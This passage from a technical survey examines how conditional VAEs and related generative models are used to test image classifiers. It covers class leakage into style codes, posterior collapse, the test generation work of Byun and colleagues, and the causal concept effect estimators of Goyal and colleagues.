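| F-CS-WAE, style codes matched to the prior class by class | 0.0015 | 42.6% | 66% |

The first four models have no label input, so the decoder can get the digit's identity only from the code. High probe accuracy is therefore not a fault in these models, but it shows that a code can have a tiny MMD and still contain a great deal of class information. Even with the penalty that β-TCVAE and FactorVAE place on dependence between the numbers in the code, the probe still recovered the class about three times in four.

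F-CS-WAE is the more serious case because it is supposed to keep the class out of the style code, yet the judging classifier assigned only 16% of its generated images to the requested digit. The classifier was right on 99.4% of real test digits. Even if it erred on 10% of the generated images, at least 74% of them would still show the wrong digit. F-CS-WAE looked excellent by other measures. Its reconstructions were almost identical to the originals, and clustering its class codes recovered the correct digit for 99.15% of images.

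A probe shows that the style code contains the class, but the decoder might ignore that information. To test this, Bach and colleagues decoded the class code from an image of one digit together with the style code from an image of another. In 96.5% of cases, the classifier assigned the result to the digit that had supplied the style code. These mixed pairs lay about 2.1 times as far from the training pairs as codes from a single image did, so the decoder's response to them could be arbitrary. However, when they moved the style code gradually from a donor of the same class to a donor of another class, the digit changed after 38% of the distance, well before the pair was that unusual. They concede that this does not fully answer the objection. The objection makes little difference to someone generating test images, because drawing the style code at random also creates pairs that were not in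 the training data.

The audit includes a CVAE only in a comparison on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Clustering its codes recovered the class for 13.3% of images, close to chance. This is weak evidence that the CVAE did not leak, because an autoencoder trained without labels scored only 22.0% on the same measure, even though its decoder received nothing but the codes. The CVAE was also a poor generator, with an FID of 396 against 83 for F-CS-WAE. Bach and colleagues did not report a probe or a count of correct images for it, and how much an ordinary, well-trained CVAE leaks remains an open question.

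If someone used the leaky F-CS-WAE to test a digit classifier, even a perfect classifier would disagree with the requested label on roughly 84% of the images. The wrong images tended to show a few digits, especially 8, so requests for an 8 would produce the correct digit more often than requests for most other digits. The tester might conclude that the classifier was good at 8s and bad at most other digits, when the pattern came entirely from the generator.

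### Choosing codes to suit the label

The last row of the table shows the effect of one remedy, comparing the style codes with the prior separately for each class during training. This reduced leakage and raised the share of correct images to 66%. A stronger method trains the encoder against a network that predicts the class from the style code. It lowered the probe's accuracy to 21%, but did not reduce the dependence between class code and style code among images of the same class. That dependence can also produce unfamiliar pairs of codes. It cannot arise in a CVAE with a one-hot label, because the label is the same for every image in a class.

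The other remedy needs no retraining. Bach and colleagues encoded the training images, calculated the mean and standard deviation of the style codes for each class, and drew new codes from a Gaussian with that mean and a quarter of that standard deviation. In the two-class example above, codes for 3s would then have mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.15, so almost none would fall on the side of the 8s. They also tried an "empirical style bank", which supplies style codes from a stored set instead of a fitted Gaussian. The averages over five training runs were:

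| Source of the style code | MNIST, requested class recognised | CIFAR-10, requested class recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | 16% | 10% |
| Narrow Gaussian for the requested class | 96% | 43% |
| Style bank | 95% | 86% |

The narrow Gaussian nearly solves the problem for digits but fails for photographs, whose codes within a class apparently do not form one compact cluster. Its images are also less varied, with a diversity score of 0.101 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.241 for the style bank.

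Both methods limit which styles can be combined with each label. Kingma and colleagues could decode one code with ten labels and get ten digits in the same handwriting. If each class has its own region of codes, a style that occurs only among 8s is no longer available for 3s, and 3s in that style may be the ones a classifier gets wrong. A test with class-specific codes can still estimate how often the classifier errs on typical images of each class, but it is less suited to finding unusual failures.

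Hope, Abdrakhmanova and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Consistent Deep Generative Models from Sparse Data via Prediction Constraints*, also select codes by class, but they don't give the label to the decoder. They train a VAE together with a predictor that estimates the class from the code. They constrain training so that the prediction error on labelled images stays below a set limit and the predictor gives an image and its reconstruction the same label. To generate a 3, they use rejection sampling, drawing codes from the standard Gaussian until the predictor is at least 95% confident that one belongs to a 3.

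They compared the result with M2, the label-controlled VAE of 2014, on MNIST. Both models encoded each image as two numbers and were trained with only 100 labelled images. Many of M2's samples did not look like the requested digit, while almost all of the new model's did. This comparison rests on a figure, with no count of the failures. Leakage may not be the main cause of M2's failures, because its decoder also picks up the mistakes of its own classifier. Hope and colleagues found that this classifier was right on only 47% of test images in a version of M2 with larger networks and a longer code.

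Rejection sampling also changes what a classifier test measures. Some of the discarded codes would have produced smudges with no correct answer, so discarding them helps. Others would have produced legible but unusual digits. Suppose a tenth of all legible images fail the threshold, and a classifier errs on 30% of those but on 2% of the images that pass. Its error rate on legible images is 4.8%, but the test would measure only 2%. The 95% also refers to the predictor's confidence about the code, so the images themselves still need to be checked.

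### A decoder that ignores the label

If the code contains all the information about the class, the decoder may stop using the label. Creswell, Mohamied and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Information Factorization*, found this when they tried to edit faces. They started with a conditional VAE that had an added adversarial network to sharpen its images. They encoded photographs of smiling people, changed the label to "not smiling", and decoded. A separate classifier classified only 22% of the resulting faces as not smiling.

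The encoder's input image includes the smile, so the encoder can store it in the code, which has many numbers, while the label is a single number. A decoder that gets the smile from the code already reconstructs the training images well, so training does little to make it use the label. Creswell and colleagues had given the KL term a weight of only 0.005 to get good reconstructions, so storing the smile in the code added almost nothing to the loss.

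In an experiment with a simpler network, the classifier found the requested expression in 18.8% of images labeled "not smiling" and 81.3% of those labeled "smiling". Apart from rounding, these add up to 100%, as they must if the decoder draws the same faces whichever label it is given. The percentages in that experiment are all multiples of a sixteenth, so it may have used as few as 16 images.

To fix this, they trained a second network to predict the smile from the code, and trained the encoder to make that network fail. The decoder then had to get the smile from the label. The success rate for "not smiling" rose from 22% to 98%, and the reconstruction error stayed the same.

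If the decoder ignores the label, two kinds of classifier test go wrong in different ways. The first generates images from random codes and scores the classifier against the requested labels. With ten equally common digits, about 90% of the images will show the wrong digit, and a good classifier will appear to be terrible. Most testers would be suspicious of such a result. The second test keeps the code, changes the label, for example from "smiling" to "not smiling", and records whether the classifier's answer changes. If the image stays the same, so does the answer, and the tester may conclude that the classifier does not use smiles even if it depends on them heavily. The tester therefore has to check that the image changed before interpreting a result of "no effect".

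### What the label leaves to the code

Even with no leakage, the "style" code can include the identities of other digits in the image. In *Adversarial Autoencoders*, Makhzani, Goodfellow and colleagues (2015) trained a label-controlled autoencoder on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. Their model replaces the KL penalty with an adversarial network that pushes the pooled codes towards the prior. Many SVHN images show part of a longer number, and the label names only the central digit. When they fixed the code and changed the label, the central digit changed while its neighbours stayed the same. The code had to store the neighbours' identities, since the decoder could not get them from anywhere else.

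This matters when a tester fixes the label and varies the code. If the classifier misreads some of the resulting 3s, the cause might be the shape of the 3 or an 8 beside it. Varying the label with the code fixed avoids this confusion because the neighbouring digits do not change.

A label can also contain too little information about the thing it names. People smile in many ways, but a yes-or-no label records only whether they are smiling. *Learning Latent Subspaces in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) raises this as an objection to removing label information from the code, as Creswell and colleagues do, because the decoder then has to reconstruct every smile from a single value.

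*Capturing Label Characteristics in VAEs* (Joy, Schmon and colleagues, 2020) proposes giving each label its own part of the code. For faces, one part describes the smile, another the hair colour, and so on, and a remaining part covers everything without a label. A small classifier for each label receives only the matching part, which forces information about the smile into the smile part. Another network learns which values of that part go with smiling and which go with not smiling. To add a smile to a face, one draws a new smile part from the values for "smiling" and keeps the rest of the code unchanged. Drawing again gives a different smile on the same face.

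This also addresses the mismatch between encoder and prior, because the model learns the distribution of values for each label along with the encoder. Joy and colleagues point out that real labels are rarely independent, so a model that treats labels as part of the code and draws them from a prior will produce combinations of labels at the wrong rates.

They tested the idea on CelebA, using 18 of its face attributes, and on chest X-rays. They moved the labelled parts of one image's code into another image's code, decoded the result, and measured how far a separate classifier's log-probabilities for it differed from those for the first image. A perfect transfer would score 0. With labels for every training face, their model scored 0.76 and M2 scored 1.14, or changes in probability by factors of about 2.1 and 3.1. With labels for only 0.4% of the faces, the scores were 1.18 and 2.12. The comparison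 favours the new model to some extent, because M2 can transfer only the label, not a particular smile. The new model's score of 0.76 is also still some way from 0. The small classifiers ensure that the smile part of the code contains the smile, but they do not stop the rest of the code from containing a copy.

The main attraction for testing a classifier is finer control. A tester could vary how broadly a person smiles, keep the label and the rest of the face fixed, and see when the classifier's prediction changes. People would still need to check the faintest smiles, since a value drawn for "smiling" may decode to a face that few people would describe as smiling.

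### A decoder that ignores the code

The opposite failure is posterior collapse, in which the encoder returns the prior for every image, so the code carries no information. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) describes it as a local optimum of the training objective. When the decoder ignores the code, putting information there raises the KL penalty without improving reconstruction, so training pushes the encoder toward the prior. The code is then pure noise, and using it would not improve the decoder's reconstructions. Researchers are still working on remedies, including *λ-VAE* (2026).

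In *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive that collapse begins when the decoder's variance, the amount of pixel noise the model assumes, exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix. That eigenvalue is the variance along the direction in which the images differ most. For example, with a linear decoder and one code number, if the variance in that direction is 4 and the decoder's variance is 1, using the code raises the average log-likelihood by 0.81 nats per image. If the decoder's variance is 4 or more, the model can treat all the differences as noise, so using the code gains nothing.

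Conditioning can make posterior collapse more likely. In *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders*, Dang, Tran and colleagues (2023) prove that correlation between the condition and the output is one cause of collapse in linear CVAEs, and they report the same effect in experiments with non-linear models. When the condition explains more of the output, the code has less left to describe. In a digit generator, the label already accounts for the differences between a typical 3 and a typical 8, so using the code improves the training objective only if it captures enough of the differences among 3s to outweigh its penalty.

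Posterior collapse reduces the diversity of the generated samples, as Song, Kim and Lee (2025) note in *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs*. In a fully collapsed CVAE, every request for a 3 gives almost the same 3. The labels may all be correct, so a check for mislabelled images may miss the problem. But 1,000 of these images provide about as much evidence as one, because the classifier will get nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong. An error bar that treats them as independent will be far too narrow.

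Usually only some of the numbers in a code collapse. A common rule counts a number as active if the encoder's mean for it has a variance above 0.01 across the data. In *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics*, Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026) compared this rule with an entropy-based one across 180 trained models, and the two disagreed on fewer than 1% of the numbers. However, both rules measure only how much a number varies. After rescaling the collapsed numbers, Clapham and colleagues could often still read the class from them. The effect was strongest in models whose prior depends on a label, as it does in some CVAEs.

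This kind of leakage is probably harmless when generating images. In the most collapsed numbers, the encoder's mean varied by only about 0.006, while the added noise has a standard deviation close to 1. If 3s had a mean of 0.006 and 8s a mean of −0.006, a guess based on a single noisy draw would be correct 50.2% of the time, barely better than chance. The decoder receives these noisy draws during training, whereas the linear probe in the 2026 audit read the encoder's means. The probe's accuracy may therefore overstate how much class information the decoder can use, particularly in models that add a lot of noise. Measuring the share of generated images that show the requested class avoids this problem.

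## Generating labelled test images with a CVAE: Byun and colleagues, 2020

The most direct way to test a classifier with a CVAE is to generate an image of a 3 and keep it if the classifier predicts another digit. Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues did this in *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers*. A shorter paper, *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (Byun and Rayadurgam, 2020), describes an early run of the same method.

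### The cost of correct labels

A test case consists of an input and its correct answer. Software engineers call the source of correct answers an oracle, and for image classifiers it is usually a person. The more accurate the classifier, the more images that person has to label to find one error. The digit classifier in this study was right on 99.15% of real validation images, which were held back from training. At that rate, someone would have to label about 118 new digits to find one error.

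Other methods save labour by altering images that already have labels. Adding fog to a photograph of a road does not change which way a car should steer, so the old label still applies. But these methods find only the errors that the chosen alterations cause and miss ordinary-looking images that the classifier gets wrong.

A CVAE generates each image from a label chosen in advance. The decoder can still draw the wrong digit or no digit at all, and Byun and colleagues had people check the images. A one-page summary of *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers* therefore goes too far in describing the method as solving the oracle problem "by construction". But people only had to check the images on which the classifier disagreed with the requested label, and they answered a yes-or-no question instead of labelling from scratch. In the MNIST experiment, this reduced the number of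 images to check from 300,256 to 1,000. At 1.7 seconds each, checking took 28 minutes instead of about 142 hours.

### A generator in two stages

The generator extends the two-stage VAE, which Dai and Wipf introduced in *Diagnosing and Enhancing VAE Models* (2019). It is meant to correct the mismatch Sohn and colleagues had identified between the encoder's codes and those drawn from the prior.

Dai and Wipf trace this mismatch to the large reward for good reconstruction. Real digits lie on a low-dimensional surface in the space of all images. Let d be the number of pixels, r the number of dimensions of that surface, and γ the variance that the decoder assumes for each pixel. Near the best solution, the training loss behaves like ½(d − r) ln γ. With d = 784 and r = 32, halving γ lowers the loss by about 260 nats, as long as the reconstructions improve to match. Bringing the pooled codes closer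 to the prior lowers the loss very little by comparison, so training can make reconstruction almost perfect and leave the codes far from Gaussian.

Dai and Wipf address this by training a second, much smaller VAE on the codes of the first. The first encoder adds noise to its codes, so they fill their whole space instead of lying on a thin surface. For the second VAE, d therefore equals r and the term in ln γ disappears, so this VAE can reach its lowest loss only by learning how the codes are distributed. To generate an image, one draws a code u from a standard Gaussian. The second decoder turns u into a first-stage code z, and the first decoder turns z into an image. The two VAEs have to be trained separately. When Dai and Wipf trained them together, the results were no better than with the first stage alone, apparently because the extra parameters were used to improve reconstruction.

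The second stage lowered the FID from 54.5 to 12.6 on MNIST and from 60.0 to 29.3 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10 it made little difference (76.7 to 72.9).

Byun and colleagues turned this model into a CVAE by giving the label to both encoders and both decoders. This should also reduce the harm from leakage. If 3s have positive first-stage codes and 8s negative ones, as in the earlier example, the second decoder can use the label to turn the same Gaussian noise into a code with the right sign for each digit. However, u itself may still contain class information.

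The MNIST generator used codes of 32 numbers and had 21.9 million parameters, about 37 times as many as the classifier it was meant to test. It took 5 hours and 21 minutes to train on one graphics card.

### Collecting disagreements

With the generator trained, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose one of the ten labels at random.
2. Draw a code u from a standard Gaussian.
3. Decode u with the label to get z, then decode z with the label to get an image.
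4. Give the image to the classifier. If the prediction matches the requested label, go back to step 1.
5. Otherwise, compare u with the codes of the images already kept for that label. If one of them is closer than a set distance, discard the new image as a near-duplicate.
6. Keep the image with its label, and repeat until there are 1,000.

The duplicate check compares codes rather than images, so it relies on different codes producing different images, which fails if the decoder ignores part of the code. The check probably removed few images here unless the distance threshold was large. Two random codes of 32 numbers are typically about 8 apart, because the 32 squared differences average 2 each and so sum to about 64. The check matters more when a search steers many codes towards the same place.

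### Searching for uncertainty

Random sampling spends most of its effort on images that a good classifier gets right. Byun and colleagues therefore also tried searching for codes whose images leave the classifier uncertain. To measure uncertainty, they switched off a random selection of the classifier's units, repeated this many times for the same image, and recorded how much the predictions varied. If σ is this variation, the score of a code u is

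w₁ (e^σ − 1)/(e^σ + 1) + w₂ Σ e^(−u²)

where the sum runs over the numbers in the code. The first term rises from 0 towards 1 as the uncertainty grows. The second is largest at the prior's centre, where every number is 0, and is meant to keep the search away from codes that random sampling would almost never produce. Byun and colleagues chose the weights w₁ and w₂ by experiment to balance the two terms.

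They searched for high-scoring codes with particle swarm optimization, which starts from a set of random codes, called particles, and moves them repeatedly. Each move depends on the particle's current velocity, the best position it has reached so far, and the best position any particle has reached.

The second term only weakly restrains extreme codes. A number equal to 3 already contributes only e⁻⁹, or about 0.0001, to the sum, so moving it to 6 barely changes the sum, even though the prior density at 6 is about 730,000 times lower than at 3. The search could therefore push a few numbers very far from zero if that made the classifier more uncertain. Using the logarithm of the prior density instead would have penalized such moves heavily.

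### Why random sampling won

Each method ran until it had kept 1,000 disagreements, and people then discarded the images that were unrecognisable or had the wrong label. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the others.

| | MNIST, random | MNIST, search | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 300,256 | 3,324 | 12,128 | 3,617 |
| Computing time | 5 min 42 s | 17 min 50 s | 6 min 57 s | 23 min 13 s |
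| Disagreements kept | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Valid errors | 663 | 310 | 687 | 542 |
| FID of kept images | 29.36 ± 0.06 | 31.11 ± 0.04 | 69.74 ± 0.19 | 66.90 ± 0.09 |
| Checking time per image | 1.7 s | 1.7 s | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
| Valid errors per 1,000 images generated | 2.2 | 93 | 57 | 150 |
| Valid errors per minute of computing | 116 | 17 | 99 | 23 |
| Valid errors per minute, including checking | 19.5 | 6.7 | 17.1 | 9.6 |

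The search found far more valid errors per image than random sampling did, 42 times as many on MNIST, but each image took about 280 times as long. The classifier has to process an image many times to produce one uncertainty score, and every particle needs a new score at every step. The 3,324 images presumably include only those the search settled on, so the yield per image overstates its efficiency.

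The search also used the checkers' time less efficiently. On MNIST, people accepted 31% of its disagreements, compared with 66% of those from random sampling. A classifier may be uncertain because a 3 has an unusual shape or because the image is a smudge, and both raise the score. Including checking time reduces random sampling's advantage from 6.7 to 2.9 times on MNIST, and from 4.2 to 1.8 times on Fashion-MNIST.

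These timings are rough. Random sampling produced about 880 images a second on MNIST but only 29 a second on Fashion-MNIST, with a generator of the same size. At the MNIST speed, the Fashion-MNIST run would have taken 14 seconds. The slower speed put random sampling at a disadvantage, so it does not explain why random sampling did better.

In their abstract, Byun and colleagues present the search as an efficient way to find errors, but their results led them to prefer random sampling, "at least with the given fitness function". That qualification matters because uncertainty can also be estimated from the probabilities that a classifier outputs in a single pass. Each step of the search would then need much less computation, although the search might still drift towards smudged images.

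FID would have been a poor substitute for the human check. On Fashion-MNIST, the search's images were slightly more realistic by FID, yet people accepted fewer of them. FID also rose from 8.80 for the MNIST generator's ordinary samples to 29.36 for the disagreements from random sampling. Some of that rise is expected because the kept images are unusual by design, and some may come from calculating FID on only 1,000 images.

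The human check also has limits. Byun and Rayadurgam report that the rejected MNIST images were either too confusing for people or mislabelled, but they do not give separate counts. The form of the question could also affect the count, since someone with less than two seconds to decide whether an ambiguous digit is a 3 may say yes, but might have called it an 8 if asked to name it.

### Were the generated images hard enough?

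The random-sampling runs also give a rough error rate. On MNIST, the classifier made valid errors on 0.22% of the generated images, compared with 0.85% of real validation images. On Fashion-MNIST, the figures were 5.66% and 7.29%. This suggests that the generated digits were considerably easier to classify than real ones, and the generated clothes slightly easier.

The error rates for generated images are somewhat too low, because a discarded near-duplicate counts as a generated image but not as an error. But to raise the MNIST rate to 0.85%, the check would have had to discard almost three in four disagreements, assuming the discarded ones were valid as often as the rest. That seems unlikely with random codes of 32 numbers. On Fashion-MNIST, discarding a little over one in five would close the gap, so those generated images may have been as hard to classify as real ones.

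The count could also miss errors because nobody checked the images on which the classifier's label matched the requested digit. If the generator drew the wrong digit and the classifier still gave it the requested label, the error went unnoticed. By the bound given earlier, if even 1% of the images showed the wrong digit, the true error rate could be above 1%.

Byun (2022), in *Manifold-based Testing of Machine Learning Systems*, closed this gap for MNIST by inspecting each of 1,000 random samples from a retrained two-stage CVAE. Of these, 977 were recognisable digits, and 976 of those showed the requested digit. Any class information in the codes rarely overrode the label, which is encouraging after the severe leakage in F-CS-WAE.

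Byun then removed the unrecognisable images, corrected the labels of the rest, and gave them to four digit classifiers of different designs. The thesis also tested two searches. Both looked for codes that made a separate auxiliary classifier uncertain, so the test images did not depend on the classifier under test. One search used the CVAE. The other used a VAE without labels and took each label from the auxiliary classifier. The error rates were:

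| Test images | LeNet | Network-in-Network | MobileNetV2 | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real validation digits | 0.59% | 0.99% | 0.80% | 0.59% |
| 977 from the CVAE, random codes | 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 994 from the CVAE, search | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 832 from the unlabelled VAE, search | 19.8% | 16.0% | 21.0% | 15.6% |

The four classifiers made 2, 0, 0 and 0 errors on the random CVAE digits, compared with the roughly 6, 10, 8 and 6 expected if those digits had been as hard as the real ones. Part of the difference is due to the cleaning, which removed digits that were too confusing to label consistently, while similar digits stayed in the validation set. But even before cleaning, the classifiers disagreed with the requested label on only 7, 4, 4 and 4 of the 1,000 images. Of those 19 disagreements, 17 were on invalid images. Without the human check, a tester would have got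 a plausible error rate for each classifier, but almost all of the errors counted would have been due to faults in the generator.

The digits may have been easy because the generator and the classifiers learned from the same training images, and a classifier usually does better on images close to those it was trained on. They may also have been easy because the generator seldom drew the rare styles of handwriting that cause errors.

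Shared training data does not always have this effect. *On Predicting Generalization using GANs* (2021) trained a label-controlled generative adversarial network on the same CIFAR-10 images as a large pool of classifiers. The classifiers' accuracy on the generated images was close to their accuracy on real test images, and the two measures ranked the classifiers in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement). The digits may therefore have been easy mainly because of this particular CVAE, rather than because they were generated.

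*How good is my GAN?* (2018) uses the same kind of accuracy to grade the generator. Ideally, this accuracy should be close to the classifier's accuracy on real validation images. In the 2020 MNIST experiment, the classifier agreed with the requested label on 99.67% of generated images and was right on 99.15% of real ones, so by that standard the generated images were too easy to classify.

The unlabelled VAE had the opposite problem. Its images revealed 130 to 175 errors per classifier, but only after someone had inspected all 1,000 images and corrected most of the labels. The automatic label was right for only 327 of the 832 recognisable digits. The search had chosen codes near the boundaries between classes, where a digit may pass for a 3 or a 5 and automatic labels are least reliable. Before correction, the classifiers disagreed with the labels on about two thirds of the images, and about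 78% of those disagreements were false alarms. The errors that remained probably depend on how one reads an ambiguous digit, so they are weaker evidence of a fault than misreading a clearly written 3 would be.

The thesis's figures for the CVAE search are inconsistent. It reports that 106 of the 994 recognisable digits had the wrong label, but also that the classifiers agreed with at least 99.8% of the original labels and at least 99.9% of the corrected ones. That is impossible if the correction changed 106 labels, so either the count is wrong or the two tests used different images. The figures for random codes do not have this conflict.

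Byun suggests that the best use of a CVAE may be to sample codes at random and keep the images that the classifier under test assigns to a class other than the one requested. This procedure had worked best in 2020. The images show the errors of one particular classifier, and a retrained version may not make the same ones.

### Photographs and runways in 2020

Byun and colleagues had planned to test four classifiers, but two of their generators were not good enough. One was for CIFAR-10, where random samples had an FID of 91.49 and even the reconstructions of real photographs were often too blurry to show what the object was. The other was for TaxiNet, a set of runway images from a prototype system for taxiing aircraft. The classifier sorted these images by the aircraft's position relative to the centre line: far left, left, centre, right or far right. The samples had an FID of 157.65, and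 reconstructions lost details such as skid marks. The paper reports no errors found for either task.

The second stage could not have solved this, because it improves the choice of codes but the first decoder still generates the image. For CIFAR-10, reconstructions of real images, which do not use the second stage, already had an FID of 78.06, so most of the problem was in the first stage.

Byun's thesis reports the same scores for these generators but limits the search for errors to MNIST, because the reconstructions for every other dataset, including Fashion-MNIST, had visibly lost quality. It warns that results from such images probably reflect the generator's weakness. The 2020 results on Fashion-MNIST deserve some of the same caution, even though people accepted 687 of the 1,000 random disagreements as valid.

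Small photographs are now less of an obstacle. In *Image Generation with a Sphere Encoder*, Yue, Jia and colleagues (2026) train an encoder to spread images evenly over the surface of a sphere, so that a random point on the sphere can be decoded into a realistic image. On CIFAR-10, their label-controlled model reaches an FID of 18.68 in one pass, and 1.65 when it encodes and decodes its own output over six steps. They also discuss the risk that long training on such a small dataset leads the model to memorise it. Copies of training images would be a weak test of a classifier trained on the same images.

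For runways, later researchers replaced the five position labels with exact measurements. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, trained a generative adversarial network to draw the view from an aircraft in a given position. They joined it to the network that steers the aircraft and proved that the aircraft would stay on the runway for every image the generator could produce. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, obtained more faithful images with a smaller decoder. It scored 0.904 for structural similarity to simulator frames, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.855 for the earlier network. These frames are greyscale and only 8 by 16 pixels, so they are much easier to draw than photographs. A proof of this kind does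 not cover features that the generator never draws, which could include skid marks.

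## Measuring how much a concept affects a classifier: the causal concept effect, 2019

A list of misclassified images does not show which features a classifier relies on. In a collection of street photographs, for example, bicycles may usually appear near cars. A classifier trained on these photographs to recognise bicycles could be accurate on similar ones whether or not it responds partly to the cars. Goyal et al. (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, used a CVAE to estimate how a classifier's output would change if a concept, such as the cars here, were edited out of the image.

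### Effect and correlation

A concept here is anything a person could name in an image, such as a car, night-time, or brightness above some level. Its causal concept effect (CaCE) on a classifier f is

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

where I is an image, f(I) is the probability that the classifier gives to one chosen class, and C is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The notation do(C = 1) comes from causal inference. It means that someone puts the concept into the image and leaves everything else as it was. Selecting photographs that already contain a car is a different operation, because those photographs also differ from the rest in other ways. The average can run over any images of interest, for example only those that the classifier gets wrong.

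In an invented example, 80% of the photographs with a car also contain a bicycle, compared with 20% of those without a car. The classifier's output for "bicycle" is 0.90 if there is a bicycle and 0.10 if there is none, and a car adds 0.05. The average output is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.79 for photographs with a car, and 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.26 for those without. The difference of 0.53 greatly overstates how much the classifier relies on cars. Adding a car to any one photograph raises the output by only 0.05, which is the causal concept effect.

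The effect can also be zero for a classifier that does use the concept. If a car raised the output by 0.3 in daylight images and lowered it by 0.3 in night images, the two changes would cancel in a collection with equal numbers of each.

### Two estimators

Goyal and colleagues train a CVAE on the classifier's training images, conditioning it on the class label and a label for the concept. They can then switch the concept while keeping the class fixed, which they do in two ways.

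Dec-CaCE uses only the decoder. It draws a code from the prior, decodes it once with the concept present and once with it absent, and subtracts the classifier's output for the second image from its output for the first. The average difference over many codes estimates how much the concept affects the classifier's output across the images the generator produces.

EncDec-CaCE starts from a real image. The encoder turns the image into a code, and the decoder uses the code to generate a new version with the concept switched. Comparing the classifier's outputs for the two versions gives an estimate of how switching the concept would have changed its output for that image. One can average these estimates over any set of images.

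If the images are too complex for the CVAE to generate, it can instead generate the activations of one of the classifier's intermediate layers, and the remaining layers then compute the output. But people cannot look at a list of activations and check that it depicts the concept.

### Bars, bathrooms and showers

To test the estimators' accuracy, Goyal and colleagues needed images in which they could change the concept directly. Each image in their first data set shows a single bar. The class is the bar's orientation and the concept is its colour, red or green. They measured the true effect by recolouring every test bar and recording the change in the classifier's output. They produced classifiers that relied on colour to different degrees by varying how often each colour appeared in each class.

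They also tried two methods that do not switch the concept on or off. ConExp (conditional expectation) is the difference between the classifier's average outputs for images with and without the concept, which is 0.53 in the bicycle example. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) uses the direction in the network's activations that separates images with the concept from other images. Its score is the share of a class's images for which a small step in that direction raises the output for that class.

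When 60% of horizontal and 40% of vertical bars were red, the classifier ignored colour and the true effect was zero. Both CVAE estimates were close to zero, while ConExp gave 0.213 and TCAV 0.766. The other results, for the output "horizontal", were:

| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect | ConExp | TCAV | Dec-CaCE | EncDec-CaCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 0.585 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.592 | 0.304 |
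| 98% | 2% | 0.476 | 0.987 | 0.967 | 0.491 | 0.262 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.395 | 0.699 | 0.968 | 0.444 | 0.041 |

The Dec-CaCE estimate was within 0.05 of the true effect in each case. The EncDec-CaCE estimate was about half the true effect in the first two cases and a tenth of it in the third.

ConExp mostly measured the composition of the data. With equal numbers of horizontal and vertical bars, a classifier that identified every orientation correctly and ignored colour would have ConExp scores of 0.98, 0.96 and 0.64 in these three cases, almost the same as the classifiers that did use colour. TCAV is harder to judge from this table because its score measures how often the output rises, not by how much, so a score of 1.000 does not contradict an effect of 0.585. Clearer evidence against TCAV comes from a separate run in which 90% of horizontal and 10% of vertical bars were red. The classifier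 still learned to ignore colour, yet the TCAV score was 1.0.

The second data set pastes an object cut out of one photograph into photographs of bathrooms and showers. The class is the type of room and the concept is the object, so adding the object or leaving it out gives the true effect. Goyal and colleagues chose the two room types that a classifier most often confuses. With a random pair of scenes, the classifier usually had no need of the object and the true effect was zero. The results for "bathroom" were:

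| Object in bathrooms / showers | True effect | ConExp | TCAV | Dec, pixels | EncDec, pixels | Dec, activations | EncDec, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.077 | 0.150 | 0.750 | 0.069 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.056 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.611 | 0.741 | 1.000 | 0.542 | 0.566 | 0.514 | 0.423 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.584 | 0.711 | 1.000 | 0.520 | 0.557 | 0.498 | 0.376 |
| 95% / 5% | 0.489 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.484 | 0.546 | 0.437 | 0.343 |
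| 99% / 50% | 0.226 | 0.365 | 1.000 | 0.173 | 0.199 | 0.152 | 0.082 |

Both pixel estimates were within 0.07 of the true value. EncDec-CaCE, which had done badly on the bars, was the closer of the two in three of five cases, though its version for activations again fell well short.

ConExp was too high throughout, but it ranked the classifiers correctly in both tables. In these experiments, classifiers trained on data with a stronger correlation generally relied more on the concept, but this need not hold elsewhere. In the run with 90% and 10% red bars, an accurate classifier that ignores colour would have a ConExp of about 0.8, higher than the 0.699 of a classifier with a true effect of 0.395.

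These conditions favoured a CVAE. The pasted object was always the same, at the same size and in the same place. More importantly, the concept was related only to the image's class, which the CVAE received as a label.

### What else changes when the concept is switched

With a perfect generator, Dec-CaCE gives a number that one could also compute from real images. Random codes decoded with class y and the concept present produce images with the same distribution as real images of class y that contain the concept. The average output for them is therefore the same too, and if the classes occur with probabilities p(y),

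Dec-CaCE = Σ p(y) ( E[f(I) | C = 1, y] − E[f(I) | C = 0, y] )

This is ConExp computed within each class and then averaged, which statisticians call a backdoor adjustment for the class. It equals the causal effect if only the class links the concept to other features the classifier uses, as it did for the bars and the bathrooms. If something else also links them, the estimate is confounded, meaning it includes the effect of something that accompanies the concept.

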